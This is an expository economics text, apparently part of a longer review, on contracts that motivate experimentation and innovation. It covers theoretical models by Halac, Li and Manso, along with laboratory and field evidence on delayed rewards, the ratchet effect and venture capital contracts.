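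Early stopping also depends on learning. Halac and colleagues show that if everyone knew the task was easy and the project had to end on some distant date, the principal would either exclude the low-ability agent or have him work until that date. By the tenth year, a high-ability inventor would be less than a third as likely as a low-ability one to still be working, so dropping late years would save little rent. Yet each late year would be worth as much as the first to an inventor who reached it. When the task may be impossible, a late year is worth little because an inventor who reaches it has grown pessimistic, so dropping it loses less.

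### Buying back the success, or charging for failure

Under the low-ability terms, the investor in effect sells the inventor the project for £16,800 and promises to buy it back if it succeeds, at a price that rises each year. Halac and colleagues compare this with contract farming, in which a company sells seeds to a farmer and agrees in advance what it will pay for the crop.

She could get the same result by paying him first and charging him for failure. He would receive £783,200 at the start and pay back £142,900 if the first year brought no success, £153,600 after the second and £834,800 after the third. The last payment is so large because it is his only incentive in the final year, whereas success in an earlier year also spares him all the later payments.

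Whenever success comes, the two versions leave him with the same total. For example, a success in the second year leaves him with £640,300 under either version. If success never comes, he loses £16,800.

Publishers use something like the second version when they require an author to return an advance if no acceptable manuscript arrives on time. The weakness of this version is that the inventor, once he had the money, would leave if he could. Under the buyback version he has already paid, so he never gains by leaving.

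The agent does not gain by hiding a first-year success until the second year, even though the price rises. The £821,400 he would receive in the second year is worth only £657,100 in the first, when he could have had £800,000. Halac and colleagues prove that the agent always discloses a success at once under these contracts.

### When the inventor cannot pay

Limited liability rules out the starting price and the charges for failure. The low-ability inventor would then keep the £16,800 that his three years of bonuses are worth to him beyond his effort. Halac and colleagues work out the best contracts under this restriction for the case where nobody discounts the future and the high-ability agent should work longer than the low-ability one. The contract may now end too early for both types, and the low-ability agent still stops no later than the high-ability one. The low-ability agent's share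 is constant, as it would be in this case without limited liability.

Both types now earn a surplus if the low-ability contract lasts more than one period. Halac and colleagues later corrected their paper to add that a one-period contract leaves the low-ability agent no surplus. In the example, a share of 71.4 per cent for one year would just compensate him for his effort, and he would have no later reward to wait for.

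### When the liar would work differently

These calculations assume that a high-ability inventor who took the low-ability terms would work in all three years. He would, because even after two failures his expected chance of success is 16 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for a low-ability inventor.

This can fail when high ability means stopping sooner. In one example from Halac and colleagues, the task is easy with probability 86 per cent, and a period's work on an easy task succeeds 95 per cent of the time for a high-ability agent and 75 per cent for a low-ability one. A high-ability agent who took the low-ability agent's three-period contract would work in only two of the periods, and which two depends on how much he discounts the future. The principal must therefore choose the contract while working out how a high-ability agent posing as low-ability would respond to it. Halac and colleagues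 find the best contract here only when nobody discounts the future. Their result that the low-ability agent never works too long holds in every case.

They expect much the same results if the agent's private knowledge concerns his effort cost or the project's prospects. But the results can change if he also has to carry out the project afterwards. *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) studies an agent who first experiments to find out whether production will be cheap and then produces. He knows from the start whether he has reason to be optimistic.

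The principal has reason not to reward failure, because it usually suggests shirking. But a pessimistic agent is also more likely to fail, so paying for failure can help the principal distinguish him from an optimistic one. Khalil and colleagues find that she may pay the pessimistic type after both failure and success, though more after success. She may even have him experiment for too long, because a long run of failures brings the two types' beliefs about production costs closer together, which leaves an optimist less to gain by posing as a pessimist.

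### A discovery only the inventor can see

Li studies private knowledge that the agent gains on the job. The parties begin with the same belief about the task, and limited liability applies again. A hard task is now slow instead of impossible. While he works, the agent may discover proof that the task is easy, such as a microscope reading that only he can interpret. This discovery earns no money and does not end the project.

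Work is worthwhile on an easy task but not on a hard one. Ideally, then, an agent with a finding should continue until he succeeds, and an agent without one should eventually give up.

Li gives an example with no discounting. With the figures scaled to a prize of £1 million, a year's work costs £125,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of success on an easy task and a 10 per cent chance on a hard one. A year's work on an easy task also has a 10 per cent chance of producing a finding. The parties start out 75 per cent sure that the task is easy.

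If the investor could also see findings, she would offer 46.1 per cent for three years as long as there were none. After a finding, she would cut the share to 25 per cent, since half of £250,000 just covers a year's work. She would earn £417,300.

This contract fails if only the inventor can see findings. If he reports one in the first year, he earns nothing beyond his effort costs from then on. If he hides it, he can work two more years for a 46.1 per cent share, which is worth £157,900 to him. So he would delay his report until the higher share ended, and the investor would earn only £409,600.

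Li proves that she can do no better than to set one schedule of shares in advance and ignore reports altogether:

| Share for success in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see findings, none so far | 46.1% | 46.1% | 46.1% | Project ends |
| Both see findings, after one | – | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Only the inventor sees findings | 44.7% | 45.1% | 46.1% | 25.0% |

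During the first three years, which Li calls the research stage, the inventor works whether or not he has a finding. After that, only an inventor with a finding thinks 25 per cent is worth working for, so the investor can tell whether he has one by whether he carries on. This contract earns her £417,100, so being unable to see the findings costs her only about £200 here.

### Why reports earn nothing and the share rises

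The investor has to make sure that the inventor doesn't gain by idling for a year or by hiding a finding. Under Li's contract, he is exactly indifferent in both cases. The investor would like to pay less after a report, because a reward for findings is especially tempting to an inventor who has secretly idled. He is more optimistic than one who has worked, so he expects more findings for each success. But she cannot pay an inventor who reports a finding less than he would earn by hiding it.

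Every inventor who has made a finding knows the task is easy, no matter when he made it, so all of these inventors value the remaining shares equally. A single schedule therefore gives each of them exactly what he would earn by staying silent, and the principal gains nothing by asking for reports.

Li shows that the possibility of fake findings does not change which contract is best. The same contract would be best if every finding came with proof, because an inventor with proof could still keep it to himself.

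The share rises because an early finding is itself a reward, and the investor has to offer more for success as that reward shrinks. An inventor who makes a finding in the first year can work for two more years at a generous share, knowing that the task is easy. That prospect is worth £153,300 to him. It is worth £105,300 after a finding in the second year and nothing after one in the third, when the share is about to drop. The low-ability inventor's share rises for a different reason, which depends on discounting, and nobody discounts here.

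### How long research lasts

Li proves that the research stage is never longer when findings are private than when they are visible. In both cases, it lasts no longer than an owner would choose. In the example, an owner who found nothing would stop after six years, while the investor stops after three, whether or not she can see findings.

In another of Li's examples, the research stage lasts six periods if both the principal and the agent can see findings, and five if only the agent can. Scaled to the same prize, the agent's expected surplus falls from £38,700 to £23,200 when findings are private, so both he and the principal are worse off. Private findings make the principal strictly worse off only if the research stage would last more than two periods when both could see them.

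More frequent findings would always help an owner, but they can leave both parties to a contract worse off. When findings are more frequent, a period without one is stronger evidence that the task is hard. An agent who idles avoids that bad news, so keeping him at work may cost more. Li gives an example where the chance of a finding on an easy task rises from 35 to 40 per cent a period, and the principal responds by shortening research from three periods to two. With the prize at £1 million, the agent's surplus falls from £45,500 to £14,100 and the principal's earnings fall from £408,100 to £407,300.

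The result depends on what kind of news the agent can hide. If a finding proves that the task is hard, and such findings are common enough that a year without one is a good sign, the principal wants the agent to stop when he gets one. A share meant for a more hopeful agent gives him no reason to continue, so the principal loses nothing if he hides the finding. If a finding is only strong evidence that the task is easy, a single schedule is close to the best contract but may not be the best.

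The best schedule also depends on whether the agent can hide success itself. If he can, and there is no discounting, he would hold back an early success until the year with the highest share, so the share can no longer rise. Li shows that the best schedule for a research stage of given length is then either constant throughout or constant until research ends and lower afterwards.

All of these contracts require commitment. If the investor could offer only spot contracts, she would cut the share to 25 per cent as soon as the inventor reported a finding. He would therefore stay silent as long as he expected a better offer, and in some cases he would never report one.

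## Checking the designs against laboratory and field evidence

An experimenter could test the rising share directly by giving people a task that ends at the first success, without telling them whether it is easy or hard. Some would get a share that rises over time, and others one that stays flat or falls. Another group would do the same task knowing its difficulty. If Wu's model is right, people offered only their current incentive cost will put off working when the difficulty is unknown, because better offers are coming, but will have no reason to wait when it is known.

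We found no experiment that tests these designs, even among work from 2025 and 2026, though one may exist. Researchers have tested some related ideas, mainly that late rewards encourage people to try new methods and that workers hold back effort when good results bring harder terms.

### Why a failure might earn more than a success

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies an agent who works for two periods. In each, he can shirk, use an old method with a known chance of success, or try a new one of unknown quality. The new method is initially less likely to succeed than the old one, but after a single success it is expected to be more likely to succeed. Success does not end the work, and the agent has limited liability.

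Suppose the inventor's old method succeeds 70 per cent of the time and costs him £20,000 of effort a year. A new method would cost him £30,000 a year. There is a 60 per cent chance that it works every time, and otherwise it never works. He can't succeed without effort, nobody discounts, and each year's success is worth £1 million to the investor. Manso's formulas give the cheapest pay that gets him to stay with the old method, or to try the new one and go back if it fails:

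| First year | Second year | Total pay for using the old method | Total pay for trying the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | £57,100 | £104,800 |
| Success | Failure | £28,600 | £0 |
| Failure | Success | £28,600 | £53,300 |
| Failure | Failure | £0 | £24,800 |

An employer who wants an inventor to try the new method pays him more for failing twice than for succeeding and then failing. A first-year success suggests that he used the old method, which is more likely to produce one. Two successes in a row suggest that he tried the new method, which produces them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the old. A first-year failure is slightly stronger evidence that he tried the new method, which fails in the first year 40 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the old.

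Paying for failure as well as for two successes therefore saves the investor about £3,600 on average. But an inventor who idles for the first year is also sure to fail, so she has to leave him a surplus of £24,800, the amount he could collect by idling. If the new method cost him less than about £26,000 a year, she would drop the payment for failure, but a success followed by a failure would still earn him nothing.

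This contract requires commitment. Under one-year contracts, rewarding first-year success would lead him to use the old method, and rewarding failure would lead him not to work. With these numbers, no series of one-year contracts gets him to try the new method.

In Manso's model, the principal waits to pay because later results help to show which method the agent chose. In Wu's model, which has a single method, a higher share later on keeps a pessimistic agent working. Evidence for Manso's contract therefore does not by itself support Wu's rising share.

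### A lemonade stand with three kinds of pay

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent recipe for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed nearly the opposite recipe.

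One group received a fixed wage, another half of all profits, and a third half of the profits from period 11 onwards. Profits are in the experiment's own currency:

| | Fixed wage | Half of all profits | Half of later profits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| At the school in the final period | 60% | 40% | Over 80% |
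| Average profit per period | 102 | 96 | 111 |
| Profit in the final period | 120 | 111 | 140 |

The third group's share rose from zero to a half, so comparing that group with the second gives a randomised test of a rising share against a flat one. The rising share led to more exploration, higher profits and lower wage costs. The fixed-wage group could also fail without losing money, but it explored less systematically and took fewer notes, so freedom to fail seems to explain only part of the result.

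People on the rising share earned nothing in the first ten periods, but they kept records about as carefully as people who earned from the start. Standard models of repeated effort predict that they would shirk during those periods, but what they learned early helped them earn more later, which gave them a reason to work. In Wu's model, early work brings the agent no such benefit, since a failed attempt only makes him more pessimistic.

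People might also have taken the offer of delayed pay as a hint that other locations were worth trying. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more people both profit-sharing schemes and assigned each person one of them by the roll of a die. Among those on the rising share, 69 per cent chose the school as their final location, compared with 39 per cent of those on the flat share, so a hint does not explain the difference.

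Risk aversion is harder to rule out. Under the flat share, more risk-averse people explored less and were less likely to end up at the school. Delayed pay may therefore work partly by protecting people from early losses, which would not matter to the risk-neutral agent in Manso's model. Ederer and Manso caution that they could not assign risk aversion at random, so some other trait correlated with it may explain the pattern.

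Two further groups had the rising share but faced dismissal after ten periods if their profits were too low. They could avoid this by staying in the business district. The group dismissed without a payment made only 47 per cent of its early choices elsewhere, compared with 59 per cent for the group that received one. Investors in several of the earlier models stop a project early to save on the agent's pay. These choices suggest that a stopping rule based on early results can also push the agent towards a safe method.

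Huang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026, without results.

Evidence from companies supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Manso cites a 2007 study by Lerner and Wulf, who found that firms giving their heads of research more long-term incentives had more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no difference. But those firms chose their own pay schemes, and firms with promising research may be more willing to offer long-term incentives.

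### Changing the odds as well as the pay

Ederer and Manso also ran a smaller experiment that comes closest to varying both how the share changes over time and the uncertainty about the task. Thirty people played two-period games about prospecting for gold. In each period they could stay at home at no cost or pay a small cost to search one of two mountains. Mountain 1 had a 50 per cent chance of yielding gold each time. Mountain 2 cost more to search and was either rich, always yielding gold, or poor, never yielding any.

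Under the flat share, players kept 10 per cent of the gold from both periods. Under the delayed share, they kept 10 per cent of the gold from the second period only. All 30 played under both, with different chances that Mountain 2 was rich:

| Chance that Mountain 2 is rich | Tried it first, flat share | Tried it first, delayed share | Principal's expected profit, flat share | Principal's expected profit, delayed share |
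|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 2 | 75.5 | 59.5 |
| 35% | 9 | 24 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| 45% | 18 | 23 | 94.2 | 103.1 |
| Not told (actually 50%) | 11 | 20 | 96.0 | 103.3 |

The clearest test is at 35 per cent, where a risk-neutral player should start with Mountain 1 under the flat share and Mountain 2 under the delayed one, and most players did. The principal would have to raise the flat share from 10 to 27 per cent to make a risk-neutral player explore. The principal's expected wage bill would then be about four times as high as under the delayed share.

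When Mountain 2 was almost certainly poor, the delayed share did badly. Seventeen of the 30 players stayed at home in the first period, as theory predicts for people who earn nothing from early success and have little to learn. Delayed rewards help only if the new method is promising enough to be worth trying.

At 45 per cent, a risk-neutral player should explore under either scheme, but 12 of the 30 did not under the flat share. Risk aversion or mistakes could also explain this.

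The experiment changes uncertainty and prospects together, so it does not isolate the effect of learning. When the chance that Mountain 2 was rich rose from 5 to 45 per cent, players became less sure what they would find, but the mountain also became more attractive. Players could always choose Mountain 1, whose odds they knew, while an inventor with a single method of unknown difficulty has no such alternative. Waiting has value for the inventor because he can postpone his attempt. In the prospecting game, players could not save an attempt for later, and success did not end the work.

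### Holding back to keep the terms easy

Agents will wait for a higher share, or try to make a job look hard, only if they think ahead to later terms. Experiments on the ratchet effect test whether people think ahead in this way. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, workers of high or low ability chose how much to produce, and firms then decided how much to charge them for the right to work. Without competition, many high-ability workers produced little at first to avoid a higher charge.

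That experiment asked people to pick an output level. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), which they published in 2018 as *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, Eric Cardella and Briggs Depew had people do real work, stuffing letters into envelopes for a university's alumni association. The workers had two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. One group knew that the rate would stay the same. For the others, it could fall to 10 cents in the second period:

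| When the rate falls | Workers | Average output in first period | Workers who made 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| If the worker makes more than 29 | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| If at least 4 in a group of 7 make more than 29 | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The same group rule, after a three-minute talk | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

Most workers could earn more by holding back. A worker of median speed would earn about $14.70 by stopping at 29, provided this did not slow him down later, and $11.25 by working as fast as he could in both periods. Cardella and Depew found that holding back did make people less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less.

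The number 29 probably did not slow workers simply by acting as a target, because workers under the group rule heard the same number and hardly slowed down. Each of them could hope that others would hold back instead. Output fell again once they could talk and agree on a plan. Both results fit workers who respond to what they will earn.

Cardella and Depew also describe a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer, who found that tree planters held back during a trial period when low output could win them a higher rate. In Chaudhuri's laboratory study, however, most able workers revealed their ability at once. The principals rarely raised their demands afterwards, so the workers had little reason to hide their ability.

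These experiments support the assumption that workers look ahead, but they leave out the learning in Bhaskar's version of the ratchet effect, where shirking misleads the principal about how difficult the job is. Cardella and Depew fixed the pay rule in advance, so nobody had to infer anything from the number of envelopes. I know of no test of the prediction that bonuses must grow with the length of the job.

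### When workers miss the threat

A large field study found almost no ratchet effect. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (2023), by Johannes Abeler, David Huffman and Collin Raymond, studied a warehouse that paid bonuses for beating a target speed. The firm randomly assigned some of 1,294 new hires to a scheme in which working faster now would make later targets harder to beat, which gave them a reason to slow down.

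The workers' effort fell by 0.1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no change. A model of fully rational workers, fitted to the same data, predicted a fall of at least 5.5 per cent. The workers did care about money, since their effort had risen by 12.5 per cent when the firm first added bonuses to hourly pay. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, effort fell by only 1.0 per cent.

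Fear of dismissal might have kept people working, so Abeler and colleagues also gave warehouse workers an online task where dismissal was not a concern. Under a scheme like the warehouse's, only 19 per cent mentioned the effect on later pay when describing the best way to work. Under a simpler scheme, 44 per cent did, and workers also held back more. In the study, published in December 2025, the researchers conclude that many workers missed part of the incentive because of the scheme's complexity. Envelope stuffers who knew that a thirtieth envelope would halve their pay had much less to work out.

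Whether the agent thinks about later bonuses matters for the rising share, because part of that share pays him not to wait. In the worked example where the inventor could hide only whether he worked, the investor earned £359,000 from the best contract. If she paid only the current incentive cost and he never thought about later bonuses, he would work from the start and she would earn the project's full value of £400,000. If he did think about them, he would idle for nearly a year and she would earn £135,000.

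The simpler contract is better only if the chance that the inventor notices is below about 15 per cent. Even among warehouse workers on the complex scheme, slightly more than that share mentioned later pay. An inventor with one large prize at stake would probably study his contract more closely, so the investor would be unwise to count on him missing it.

### What founders' contracts show

Venture capital contracts are the closest match to the investor and inventor in the examples. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) compares such contracts with the predictions of theory. The data cover 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms, according to Kaplan and Strömberg's separate summary of their research, *Evidence on the Venture Capitalist Investment Process*.

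Venture capital contracts separate a founder's claim on the company's money from votes, board seats and control. Kaplan and Strömberg find that these rights often depend on later events, and that the founder's claim grows when the company does well. This supports the general idea that investors use a founder's share as an incentive.

It does not show how the share changes as time passes without a success. Suppose a founder holds 30 per cent and gets another 5 if a prototype works within two years. A success after that date earns him less than an earlier one, which looks like a frontloaded share. He may have accepted those terms because the investor feared he would delay, or because he was confident and wanted to prove it.

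Kaplan and Strömberg say their findings also fit theories in which contracts screen founders in this way, but most closely match theories about who should control a company as its fortunes change.

Vesting is also hard to interpret. A founder whose shares vest over four years keeps more of them the longer he stays, regardless of how hard he works or how difficult the project proves. His share can look backloaded, but Kaplan and Strömberg interpret vesting as protection against a founder who might threaten to leave unless he gets better terms.

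The 2003 paper also tracks how rights change from one financing round to the next. These changes are a poor test of Bergemann and Hege's falling share, partly because founders sell part of the company in each round. Later rounds also take place only if someone still wants to invest, so many companies that reach them have had good news. The share in the models, however, applies to a project that has not yet succeeded.

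A better test would use the terms promised at the start. The venture capital firms gave Kaplan and Strömberg their internal analyses of many investments as well as the contracts. Researchers could use such files to rate how uncertain each project looked at first, then check whether founders of the more uncertain projects were promised relatively more for a late success. The result would only be suggestive, because investors may also choose different founders for uncertain projects.
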